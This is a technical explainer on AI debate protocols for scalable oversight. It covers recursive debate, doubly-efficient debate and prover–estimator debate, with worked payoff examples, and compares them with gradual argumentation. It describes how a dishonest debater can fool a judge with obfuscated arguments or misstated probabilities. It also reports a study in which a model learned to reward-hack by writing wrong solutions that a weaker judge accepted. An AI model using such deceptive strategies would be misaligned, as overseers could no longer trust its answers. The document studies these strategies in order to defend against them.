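# Probabilities on subclaims in recursive AI debate, compared with gradual argumentation

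## Two ways to put numbers on an argument tree

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot answer alone. Two models argue about an answer, a weaker judge (a person or a smaller model) decides who won, and training rewards the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. The hope is that a judge can recognise a mistake they would have missed on their own once an opponent points it out.

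A single debate proves little on its own. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said in a 2021 interview on Filan's AXRP podcast that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the other side raised the criticisms worth raising. Debate does offer a training signal that should push models towards correct answers over many rounds, and there is some recent evidence that it can. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model only wrote solutions, it soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. When it also played a critic attacking those solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%.

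Those debates were short: a solution, a critique, sometimes a rebuttal. Larger arguments need more structure.

### Recursive debate

Suppose two debaters are asked whether most of nine published studies support a certain drug. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar question. One debater, the prover, answers yes and splits the answer into nine subclaims, one per study, that the study is sound and found that the drug works. The prover says that six of the nine are true. The opponent distrusts study 4 and picks it. The prover then splits the claim about study 4 into three: patients were assigned the drug at random, those who dropped out do not change the result, and the researchers reported the analysis they had planned. The opponent picks the third. The judge only has to compare the reported analysis with the plan that the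 researchers registered before the trial, without assessing the other eight studies. If the two differ, the prover loses the whole debate.

In recursive debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims, the debate moves to one of them, the prover splits that one again, and the judge checks only the last subclaim. Before the debate starts, everyone agrees on a combining rule, written $M_D$ in the debate papers, which is a function that gives the truth value of a claim from the truth values of its subclaims. For the nine studies the rule is a majority vote, so five true subclaims are enough. For study 4 it is AND, so all three subclaims must be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol that also uses the combining rule as a first check on the prover. A prover that answers yes but marks only four studies as true has contradicted itself and loses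 immediately.

Recursive debate is attractive because the judge looks at only one leaf instead of the whole tree. With $q$ subclaims per claim (the width) and $d$ levels (the depth), the full tree has $q^d$ leaves. For example, a tree with nine subclaims per claim and three levels has 729 leaves.

Whether one leaf is enough depends on two guarantees. Completeness means that an honest prover can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that an opponent can deny a dishonest prover its reward. A protocol needs both. If a judge rejects every argument, for example, soundness is perfect but an honest prover can never win.

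### When nobody can find the false step

The original proof that debate works assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so the opponent would find any false subclaim. Real models have limited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest prover can exploit this limit, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument contains an error that both debaters know is there but neither can locate.

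The standard example is a number $N$ that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test, Miller–Rabin, shows that $N$ is composite, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still count factoring among the problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that $N$ is prime. It divides the candidate factors from 2 up to the square root of $N$ into nine intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor of $N$. These nine claims are combined with AND. Exactly one of them is false, because the smaller prime factor lies in one of the intervals. Both debaters know this because they have run the test. But an opponent who could reliably identify the false claim at this and every later split could factor $N$. So the opponent guesses, and if the prover has chosen intervals that look equally likely, it guesses wrong eight times out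 of nine. The prover then divides the chosen interval into nine again. By the time the intervals are small enough for the judge to check by division, the debate has almost certainly reached a true claim, and the prover wins with a false answer.

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe that uses only logic, with no number theory. To defend a false claim F, the prover picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that looks about 50% likely, then asserts that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, since a false statement implies anything. If A is true, the first assertion is true and the second is false, because F is false. So exactly one assertion is false, and nobody can tell which. The prover can break up each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 leaves, one of them false, and each has a chance below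 0.1% of being that one.

The judge can't side with the opponent whenever it reports an error that it cannot locate, because a dishonest opponent can report the same thing about a correct argument. Suppose an honest prover defends a long and correct proof, and the opponent insists that there must be a mistake in it somewhere. The judge checks a step and finds it correct, but this would nearly always happen even if a dishonest prover were defending a flawed proof. The judge therefore gives up soundness if it believes the prover in both cases, and completeness if it believes the opponent in both.

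Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would fool a careful judge. An honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof about primality tests is far easier to find than a factor of $N$. They worried instead about debates between people about physics problems, where they could build false argument trees that looked much like honest ones. The evidence for this is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had constructed such arguments and looked them over, but had not robustly shown by experiment that the trick works. The logic of the construction is sound, though, and that is enough to show that a protocol cannot simply assume the opponent will find the flaw.

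### A probability as an answer

In the earlier example with nine intervals, if the judge asks which claim is false, the opponent can truthfully say only that each one has about a 1/9 probability of being false. It can give that answer if the rules accept probabilities, but has to guess if they require it to name one interval.

It also changes what the prover can gain. Suppose the opponent gives each claim an 8/9 chance of being true, and the prover moves the debate to an interval that contains no factor. The opponent's probability for that claim is off by 1/9. If the prover obfuscates again one level down, the probability there is off by at most about 1/81. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build prover–estimator debate on this observation. The opponent, whom they call the estimator, only states probabilities, and the prover's reward is proportional to the errors it can expose in them, which are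 very small when the prover obfuscates.

Probabilities alone do not remove the symmetry. A dishonest estimator can just as easily assign a 1/9 doubt to each of nine true claims, so a protocol has to penalize bad estimates.

Nine separate probabilities do not fully describe what the opponent knows, because they leave out the fact that exactly one claim is false. If the nine claims were independent, each true with probability 8/9, the chance that all of them are true would be $(8/9)^9$, or about 35%. That would mean a 35% chance that $N$ is prime, when both debaters know that it is composite.

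To keep that knowledge, the opponent has to state a joint distribution, which gives a probability for every combination of truth values. Nine claims have $2^9 = 512$ combinations. Here the nine combinations with a single false claim get 1/9 each, and the other 503 get 0, including the one in which every claim is true. The probability of a single subclaim, 8/9, is its marginal probability, the sum of the probabilities of all combinations in which that subclaim is true. The marginals don't determine the joint distribution, since many joint distributions share the same marginals. Barnes and Christiano encountered the smallest case of this in their debates, where exactly one of two claims is false. An honest debater who gives 50% to each claim leaves out that fact, which is the most important thing it knows.

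### Gradual argumentation

A separate field, formal argumentation, has put numbers on arguments for different reasons. It began with graphs in which arguments attack one another, which Dung introduced in 1995. Later work added support links and then scores, which led to the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). A QBAF is a graph of arguments with attack and support links, in which each argument has a base score, usually between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics is a rule that computes each argument's strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters. The quantitative work grew out of decision support. *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation* (Baroni, Romano and colleagues) scores the positions that engineers put forward in design debates. *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates*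 (Rago, Toni and colleagues) addresses "wicked" decisions, where knowledge is incomplete or conflicting and the people involved disagree. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) lets an assistive robot weigh a caregiver's wishes against those of the person receiving care. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) turns speeches in the European Parliament into arguments that attack or support the provisions under debate.

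In a QBAF, "the drug works" is an argument with a base score of, say, 0.5. Six studies support it and three attack it, each with its own base score, and a complaint about the statistics in study 4 attacks that study. The formula works from the leaves to the top and returns a strength for "the drug works", without a debater picking a path or a judge checking a leaf. This strength expresses how acceptable the argument is, given everything for and against it in the graph, rather than the probability that the drug works.

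### Doubt about the parts, doubt about the whole

Both approaches start with numbers on the parts of an argument tree and end with a verdict on the top claim, so the same two questions apply to each.

In debate, the probability that a majority of the nine subclaims are true is the total probability, under their joint distribution, of all combinations with five or more true subclaims. The result therefore depends on how the studies are related. If each subclaim has a marginal probability of 0.6 and they are independent, the majority claim has a probability of about 0.73. If all nine studies relied on the same laboratory test, so that the subclaims are either all true or all false, the probability is 0.6. A gradual semantics computes one strength from nine scores, so the shared test affects the result only if someone adds it to the graph.

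A small change in the parts of an argument can overturn its conclusion. If five of nine studies support the drug, the majority is lost when one of them turns out to be bad, whereas if six do, it takes two. Li and colleagues give a larger example, in which 50 of 99 papers support a claim. An opponent who wants to be sure of the result has to check all fifty, because a single bad paper overturns it. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument this sensitive if it relies on fuzzy human judgment at every step. In gradual argumentation, the worry is about the base scores, which somebody has to choose. Cunningham and colleagues gave every speech argument a base score of 0.2 because that produced reasonable results in early trials. Such a choice needs to be checked against other values, and they report that other values barely changed the interpretation.

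The word "stability" means different things in the two literatures. In the debate papers, it means that if each subclaim has a small probability of being wrong, the probability that the claim above it is wrong is at most a fixed multiple of that. In gradual argumentation, it often refers to a much more modest principle. As Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) state it in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, an argument without attackers or supporters keeps its base score as its strength.

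A formula can satisfy the stability principle and still be very sensitive. For their examples, Kampik and colleagues use a simple rule that adds the strengths of an argument's supporters to its base score and subtracts those of its attackers. An isolated argument keeps its base score, so the rule satisfies the principle, but raising the strength of each of nine supporters by 0.1 raises the conclusion's strength by 0.9. A formula can also violate the principle and be fairly insensitive. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a scoring rule for reviewing AI-generated metadata that turns the base scores of isolated arguments, which range from 0 to 1, into strengths between 0.50 and 0.73. Moving such an argument's base score from 0 to 1 therefore changes its strength by only 0.23.

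## Stating a probability that an opponent can have checked

Debaters stated probabilities in two designs before prover–estimator debate. In physics debates at OpenAI in 2020, the debaters were people, and nobody could check their numbers. In a 2023 protocol, the debaters are models, and an opponent who doubts a probability can have human raters check it.

### Physics debates between people

The OpenAI team began testing debate in 2019, with people standing in for the models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One problem is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The judge had at most ten minutes to choose, and the team wanted judges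 to be right more than 90% of the time.

Barnes told Filan that the debaters knew more physics than the judges, who came from the online task market Mechanical Turk. Judges from a similar service, Positly, were often inattentive, so the team added a screening test. It accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong.

Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used words in two senses. One debater used "the iceberg" to include the trapped air in one part of an argument and exclude it in another. The team responded by adding recursion and cross-examination. In cross-examination, a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know what was said after that point, so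 it cannot adjust its answer to fit. Models are easy to copy, but for people the team proposed using a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team was looking for dishonest strategies that win and rules that stop them. Its findings are better evidence that a strategy exists than of how often it succeeds.

### Scoring a stated probability

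Many claims in these debates were uncertain, and a rule that rewards the better answer penalizes a debater for admitting uncertainty. In Barnes and Christiano's example, a claim is 98% likely to be true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. Such a claim turns out true 98 times in 100, and in those cases the exaggerated number looks better.

Their remedy was a proper scoring rule, under which a debater maximizes its expected score by stating the probability it believes. One such rule gives each debater the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome. Under this rule, the exaggerator scores 0.02 more than the honest debater when the claim is true and 5.3 less when it is false. On average, it scores about 0.09 less per claim.

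They also had a remedy for cases where exactly one of two claims, A and B, is false. The honest debater says that A is 50% likely and that B is 0% likely if A is true, so the probability that both are true is 0.

None of this solved the problem of obfuscated arguments. One of the argument trees that Barnes and Christiano published concerns a ball on a string attached to a pole. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could not find the faulty step, and put a probability on each subclaim. A reader pointed out in the comments that these probabilities "doubt each component equally", as anyone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether the team had shown the transcripts to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. The reply was, "Not systematically; I would be excited about people doing these experiments."

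So the probabilities could not show that the honest debater knew any physics.

Checking a leaf hardly helps either. Barnes and Christiano also drew partial trees for honest arguments. Each tree had about thirty nodes with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement over any leaf was roughly 100% against 96%. If the judge finds such a leaf true, the evidence favours the more confident debater by a factor of only 1/0.96, or about 1.04. It would take 74 such leaves, all independent and all true, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

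The judge's mistakes easily outweigh evidence this weak. Suppose the honest debater says 99.99%, the opponent says 96%, and the leaf is true. Under the logarithmic rule, the honest debater gains 0.04 if the judge gets it right and loses 6 if the judge gets it wrong. If the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in a hundred, the honest debater loses on average. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that the judge would often have to be at least 99% confident, which they say is probably unreasonable.

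### A probability about raters

A claim about a ball on a string is either true or false, so checking it once gives very weak evidence about whether 96% was a good estimate. A probability is much easier to test when it describes something repeatable, such as how often people give a certain answer.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) builds a protocol on probabilities of this kind. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater and the judge both need only limited computing power, even if the dishonest debater has no limit. The debaters argue about the result of a plan, a list of instructions that anyone could in principle carry out with enough human help. Some instructions are mechanical and others call for human judgement. The protocol treats a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen rater, so the probability of a yes is the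 share of raters who would say yes.

Their example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, drop every study with a clear methodological flaw, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, and statistically analyze the remaining studies. Raters may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, since that is a matter of judgement.

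The first debater claims that the plan returns "yes" with probability at least 2/3, and the opponent disputes this. They go through the plan together, writing down a 0 or a 1 at each step. Suppose they reach the question of whether a particular study has a clear flaw.

1. The first debater states the probability that the next value is 1, given the earlier values on which this step depends. Here it says 3/4, meaning that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw.
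2. The two debaters produce a random number together. Each gets a number between 0 and 1 from an independent copy of the other, and they add the two and drop the whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the result is 0.33.
3. The next value is 1 if the random number is at most the stated probability, and 0 otherwise. Since 0.33 is below 0.75, the debaters record a flaw and leave the study out.
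4. The opponent either lets the debate continue or stops it. If it stops the debate, the judge puts the question to many raters. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, and loses if it isn't.
5. If the opponent never stops the debate, the last value in the transcript decides who wins.

The debaters produce the random number together so that neither can steer the draw. As long as one of them picks its number uniformly at random, the fractional part of the sum is also uniformly random, whatever the other picks. Cross-examination prevents a debater from choosing its number to fit the other side's, because it uses a copy of the debater that has not seen that number.

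The answer is drawn at random, even though most raters would say that the study is flawed, because the original claim is about how often the plan returns "yes" when a random rater makes each judgement. A quarter of those raters would keep the study, so if the debaters always wrote down the majority's answer, they would be working out the result of a different plan.

In another version of the protocol, the first debater, instead of the researcher, writes the plan and a justification for it, and the debate includes checking that justification.

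During training, the debaters predict what raters would say, and the raters answer only when the opponent stops a debate. Once the model is in use, nobody consults raters, and users trust the first debater's answer unless the opponent objects.

### Small errors over many steps

The judge has to allow for small errors in the stated probabilities, because a sample of raters gives only an estimate of the share. A dishonest debater can exploit this by shifting every probability slightly in its own favour. Over thousands of steps, errors too small to catch could add up to a wrong result.

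Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out with an assumption about the plan. Write $M$ for the plan, $x$ for the question it is meant to answer, and $O$ for the raters, who give random answers to questions $z$. The plan is $K$-Lipschitz at $O$ if, for any other set of raters $O'$,

$$\sup_x \left| P[M^{O}(x)=1] - P[M^{O'}(x)=1] \right| < K \sup_z \left| P[O(z)=1] - P[O'(z)=1] \right|.$$

If each rater probability changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the plan's final answer changes by less than about $K$ times that amount.

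The 2024 version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* contrasts two ways of summarizing yes-or-no answers from a population: the average, which barely changes if a few answers are wrong, and whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, which a single error can flip. Suppose 100 people are all certain to answer no. If each of them instead has a 1% chance of saying yes, the probability that the number of yes answers is odd rises from 0 to about 0.43, so a change of 0.01 in each input changes the result by about 0.43. If a plan instead picks one of the 100 people at random and returns their answer, the probability of a yes changes by only 0.01, so the plan's $K$ is about 1.

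A majority vote falls in between. Suppose all raters agree that five of nine studies support a drug and that four do not. If the chance of a yes falls from 1 to 0.99 for each of the five, the chance that all five still get a yes, as the majority requires, is $0.99^5$, or about 0.951. That is a drop of about 0.049, almost five times the drop of 0.01 for each study, so $K$ is about 5.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that any estimate of what raters think contains small errors, and that computing a plan's result accurately has little meaning if such errors can overturn it. This is convincing for plans that depend on whether a count is odd or even, which nobody would use to settle a medical question, but less convincing for a close majority vote, which people do use.

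### What a check costs

The protocol sets its precision with $d = \lceil 150K \rceil$, which is unrelated to tree depth. When the opponent stops the debate, the judge draws $192d^2 \log 100$ samples. The first debater loses if the sample share differs from the probability it stated by $1/(4d)$ or more.

For the easiest interesting case, $K = 1$, this gives $d = 150$ and a tolerance of 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. A debater who said 3/4 would win only if the sample share fell between about 74.83% and 75.17%. With natural logarithms, the number of samples is

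$$192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so a tolerance this small needs millions of answers. The sample also grows with the square of $K$, so the majority vote with $K = 5$ would need about 500 million answers.

In return, the protocol comes with a proof. If the plan returns "yes" with a probability above 2/3, an honest first debater wins at least 3/5 of the time. If that probability is below 1/3, a dishonest one wins at most 2/5 of the time, however much computing power it has. In the proof of soundness, the 2/5 limit is the sum of 1/3, 1/150 for shaded probabilities, 1/25 for misleading samples when the opponent stops the debate, and 1/50 for the opponent's own estimation errors. Repeating the debate and going with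 the majority widens the gap. A debater with a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent debates wins the majority about 98% of the time.

Under the theorem, the number of human answers does not depend on the length of the plan. But at these constants, one dispute takes about 20 million answers. Running the plan directly, with one random rater for each judgement, takes one answer per judgement, so a dispute takes fewer answers only if the plan contains more than about 20 million judgements. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that the protocol saves human effort when $K$ grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

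The constants are not the best possible. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, cuts the sample for $K = 1$ to about 3.3 million. The version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, also uses different constants, and the paper advises readers who are unsure to trust those. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls it a fairly simple theorem and gives a few lines of code for a single step of the protocol, in which Alice states a probability, Bob accepts or rejects it, and Vera checks it if Bob rejects. The random draw is a fixed part of the code, so the debaters do not have to produce it together. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version also requires the Lipschitz condition only for the question under debate, while the paper requires it for every question, which makes the Lean theorem slightly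 stronger.

The protocol also demands a lot of the debaters. In the proof for $K = 1$, an honest first debater predicts the share of raters to within 1/1200 at almost every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that their model may overestimate the power of AI systems here, and ask whether debaters with approximate knowledge of human judgement would be enough. Raters can also be wrong. If three quarters of them see a flaw in a sound study, 3/4 is still the correct answer under this protocol.

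### Writing the whole argument out

Obfuscated arguments do not work against this protocol, because the first debater has to write out every step and the opponent can check each one. In the earlier example, a dishonest debater falsely claims that a number $N$ is prime because no interval contains a factor. Under this protocol, the debater can't assert that an interval contains no factor and leave the proof for later. If $N$ has 2,048 bits, a full argument by trial division would cover more than $10^{308}$ candidate factors, which is too many for any debater to write down.

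An honest debater is under the same restriction. In recursive debate, the debaters write out only the subclaims along one path, but here the first debater must produce the whole transcript and the opponent must examine all of it. The judge only has to read the disputed step and the values it depends on.

Barnes and Christiano discussed this trade-off in the comments on their 2020 post. A reader suggested that both debaters write out their arguments in full at the start, so that the honest one could find and quote an unsupported statement. The reply was that this works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write down. This limits debate to the complexity class MA, in which a judge with access to random numbers can check a written proof of manageable length. The original hope was that debate could reach PSPACE, the problems a computer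 can solve with a manageable amount of memory, for which a written argument may be exponentially long.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy without a full written argument that people can check. In prover–estimator debate, they bring back recursion and have the opponent state the probabilities.

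## The rules and payoffs of prover–estimator debate

In prover–estimator debate, the prover chooses which subclaim to debate next and bets on whether the estimator's probabilities are too high or too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected its rules and proofs in July 2026. In the corrected version, the estimator states a joint distribution over all the subclaims that a claim is split into, and the marginal probability of the chosen subclaim carries over to the next level.

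### The moves

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the combining rule, the depth $d$ and a number $\rho$, the largest factor by which the probability of an error may grow from the subclaims to the claim above them. The payments use the inverse of this number:

$$r = \frac{1}{\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{init}} = r^{d+1} \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat z = A(x)), \qquad r_k = r^k \cdot A^k \cdot \left(M_D(z^k) - \hat p_k\right).$$

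The round number $k$ falls from $d$ at the top of the tree to $0$ at the leaf. In our example, $x$ is again the question of whether most of nine studies support a drug.

1. The prover answers the question. Its answer $A(x)$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. The estimator states the probability $\hat p_d$ that the right answer is yes. The program that runs the debate draws a bit $\hat z$, which is 1 with that probability. If $\hat z$ matches the prover's answer, the prover receives $r^{d+1}$, and otherwise nothing. (The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\ldots)$ stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.)
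3. The prover says whether the estimator's current probability $\hat p_k$ is too low, about right or too high. In the formula, this bet is $A^k = 1$, $0$ or $-1$.
4. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims, here one for each study.
5. The estimator gives a joint distribution over the truth values of the subclaims.
6. The program draws one combination $z^k$ from this distribution and applies the combining rule to it. The result $M_D(z^k)$ is 1 if the drawn combination makes the current claim true, and 0 if not.
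7. The prover receives $r_k$, which may be negative.
8. The prover picks one subclaim. This becomes the current claim, its marginal probability becomes the current probability, and the debate returns to step 3 one level down.
9. At the leaf, the prover bets one last time on the direction of the error. The judge then decides whether the leaf holds, and the judge's answer $O$, again 0 or 1, takes the place of the combining rule: $r_0 = A^0 \cdot (O - \hat p_0)$.

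The game is zero-sum, so the estimator loses whatever the prover receives.

In the last step, the prover must give the judge evidence to look at, such as the page of a trial's registration that lists the planned analysis. As a safeguard, this evidence comes from a copy of the prover that has seen the question but none of the debate, as in cross-examination. The evidence is therefore drawn from the same fixed body of proof whichever leaf the debate reaches.

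### What the prover can bet on

Suppose the claim's current probability is 0.4 and the prover bets that it is too low. The prover gains $0.6\,r^k$ if the drawn combination makes the claim true and loses $0.4\,r^k$ if it makes the claim false. If the estimator's new distribution also gives the claim a probability of 0.4, the prover's average gain is zero. If the new distribution gives it 0.7, the average gain is $0.3\,r^k$. The payoff in each round therefore checks whether the probability the estimator gave a claim is consistent with the probabilities it gave the subclaims.

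Under the paper's rules, the combining rule settles this check by arithmetic, and the judge has no part in it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a simplified account for the Alignment Forum, instead has the judge decide in every round whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent.

The prover has to choose the direction of its bet before it sees the new distribution. An estimator that is honestly unsure will seldom give a claim and its parts probabilities that agree exactly. If the prover could see those probabilities before betting, it could profit from every small discrepancy without knowing anything about the subject.

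A forecaster is ordinarily called miscalibrated if the claims it gives 80% don't turn out true 80% of the time. The bets are a stricter test, because the result also depends on what the prover knows. Suppose an estimator gives 0.8 to each of many leaf claims, and 80% of them are true. A prover that can't tell the true ones from the false ones and always bets "too low" gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 the fifth time, so it averages zero. A prover that can tell them apart always bets in the right direction and gains 0.32 on average. Being unsure therefore hurts the estimator only where the prover knows better, so the estimator can safely admit that it is unsure when it faces an obfuscated argument.

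It also follows that the prover gets no reward for a general complaint, such as that the estimator is vague or that its numbers look odd. The prover has to say whether a number is too high or too low, and that claim can be confirmed only by the estimator's own numbers one level further down and, at the leaf, by the judge.

An honest prover that knows the answers can easily tell whether a probability is too high or too low. Every claim in the tree is either true or false, so any error in its probability must be too low for a true claim and too high for a false one.

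### A lie about nine studies

Suppose six of the nine studies are sound and found that the drug works, so the answer to the question is yes. The tree has a single level, so $d = 1$, and the judge checks one study directly. The majority fails only if at least two of the six good studies fail. If each fails with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected number of failures is $6\varepsilon$, so the probability of two or more failures is at most $3\varepsilon$. The right value of $\rho$ is therefore 3.

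With $\rho = 3$, the ratio $r$ is 1/3. The initial payment is either 1/9 or 0, the consistency payment has a weight of 1/3, and the payment at the leaf has a weight of 1.

The prover honestly answers yes. The estimator knows this is right but reports a probability of 0.4. The random bit matches the prover's answer 40% of the time, so the prover's expected payoff is $0.4 \times 1/9$, or about 0.044. An honest estimator would have reported 1 and lost 0.111. So far, the lie has reduced the estimator's expected loss by 0.067.

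The prover bets that 0.4 is too low and lists the nine studies. The estimator now tries to choose probabilities for the studies that still imply 0.4, because the prover gains from any rise. It also tries to stay as close to the truth as possible on each study, because the prover may take any one of them to the judge. It does both by correlating its doubts. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the true combination, with six good studies and three bad ones. It divides the other 0.6 equally among the 15 combinations in which two of the six good studies also fail, or 0.04 each. A majority still holds with probability 0.4. Each good study fails in five of the 15 combinations, which total 0.2, so its marginal probability is 0.8.

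The draw gives a majority 40% of the time, and the prover then gains $1/3 \times 0.6 = 0.2$. The other 60% of the time, the prover loses $1/3 \times 0.4$, or about 0.133. The prover's average gain is 0, so the estimator has passed the consistency check.

The prover picks one of the good studies and bets that 0.8 is too low. The judge finds that the study is sound, and the prover gains $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

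In total, the prover expects $0.044 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.244$. It would have received 0.111 against an honest estimator. The estimator's lie saved it 0.067 at the start but lost it 0.2 at the end, leaving it 0.133 worse off.

The table gives the average payments for several other ways the estimator could have continued after its first report. In each case, the prover always bets "too low" and picks a good study.

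| Estimator's strategy | First probability | Implied probability of a majority | Probability of each good study | Initial payment | Consistency payment | Leaf payment | Prover's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Lies, then stays consistent | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.244 |
| Lies, then tells the truth | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.244 |
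| Lies, then lies more | 0.4 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.044 | −0.133 | 0.333 | 0.244 |
| Lies, then doubts each good study independently | 0.4 | 0.655 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 0.2 | 0.330 |
| Honest at first, then lies | 1 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.111 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 |

Once the estimator has given a probability of 0.4, its loss can't fall below 0.244. The loss is the same whether the estimator admits the error at the next level, maintains it until the judge rules, or exaggerates further.

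The estimator loses more if its doubts are independent. If each of the six good studies fails with probability 0.2 regardless of the others, at least five of them survive about 66% of the time. That is too high to match the 0.4, so the estimator is penalised at the consistency check and again at the leaf. A lying estimator does best if the studies fail in pairs, because two failures are enough to overturn the majority and further failures don't change the result. It must also spread the pairs evenly. If it always doubted the same two studies, their marginal probabilities would drop to 0.4, and the prover would take one of them to the judge and gain 0.6.

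In the last row, the estimator tells the truth about the main claim and starts lying about the studies. This gains it 0.333 at the consistency check and loses it 0.333 at the leaf, so it breaks even.

### Why the lie costs more than it gains

The consistency check alone would not stop the estimator from lying. Suppose all three payments had a weight of 1. An honest estimator would pay 1 in total, while one that reports 0.4 and stays consistent would pay $0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6$, so lying would be profitable. An error of 0.6 about the main claim can shrink to an error of 0.2 about each study, which is what $\rho = 3$ means for this split. The payments triple from one level to the next to offset this shrinkage.

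The completeness proof of Brown-Cohen and colleagues applies the same reasoning to a tree of any depth. The honest prover follows a simple strategy. It bets "too low" on every true claim and "too high" on every false one, and it always continues with the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth. Write $\varepsilon_{d+1}$ for the estimator's error about the main claim and $\varepsilon_k$ for its largest error about any subclaim in round $k$. Compared with an honest estimator, a lying one then expects to gain

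- $r^{d+1}\varepsilon_{d+1}$ from the initial payment,
- at most $r^k(\rho\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_{k+1})$ in each round from $k = d$ down to $k = 1$, and
- $-\varepsilon_1$ at the leaf, where the judge exposes whatever error remains.

The middle term needs some explanation. The estimator's error about the current claim, $\varepsilon_{k+1}$, lowers its payoff and raises the prover's. The estimator can reduce this penalty by misstating the probabilities of the subclaims, but if each is off by at most $\varepsilon_k$, the combined effect of these errors on the current claim is at most $\rho\varepsilon_k$.

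Since $r\rho = 1$, the middle term equals $r^{k-1}\varepsilon_k - r^k\varepsilon_{k+1}$. Whatever the estimator gains in one round through false subclaims is exactly what it owes for them in the next. When we add up all the rounds, everything cancels except the error about the main claim:

$$\left(r^{d+1} - r^d\right)\varepsilon_{d+1}.$$

For $\rho$ above 1, this is negative whenever the estimator lies about the main claim. The estimator gains $r^{d+1}\varepsilon_{d+1}$ from the lie at the start but later loses at least $r^d\varepsilon_{d+1}$, which is $\rho$ times as much. For the nine studies, the formula gives $(1/9 - 1/3) \times 0.6 = -0.133$, the same loss as in the run.

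A second level doesn't help the estimator. Suppose each study claim must also be split, and the prover divides the claim about study 4 into random assignment, dropouts and planned analysis, combined with AND. For three true claims under AND, $\rho$ is again 3. The weights are now 1/27 for the initial payment and 1/9, 1/3 and 1 for the rest. An estimator that reports 0.4 and then gives study 4 a probability of 0.8 can also pass the next consistency check by saying that, with probability 0.2, exactly one of the three parts fails. Each part then gets about 0.933. The judge finds the chosen part to be true, and the estimator loses 0.067. If it had admitted the error in the first round, it would have lost $1/9 \times 0.6$, which is also 0.067. The error shrinks by a factor of three at each level while its weight triples, so the estimator loses the same amount whenever it admits the error.

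### What the honest prover needs

Under these rules, an honest prover's expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, regardless of the estimator's strategy or computing power. This guarantee requires that the prover know the correct answer to every subclaim it creates and that every split it makes respect the agreed $\rho$. If each condition fails on at most 1% of questions, the guarantee holds on at least 98% of them.

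The prover needs to know much more than the answer to the main question. In the nine-study debate, it has to know which six studies are good, or it could take a bad one to the judge and bet in the wrong direction. A prover that knew only from a reliable review that most of the studies support the drug would have the right answer but couldn't safely defend it.

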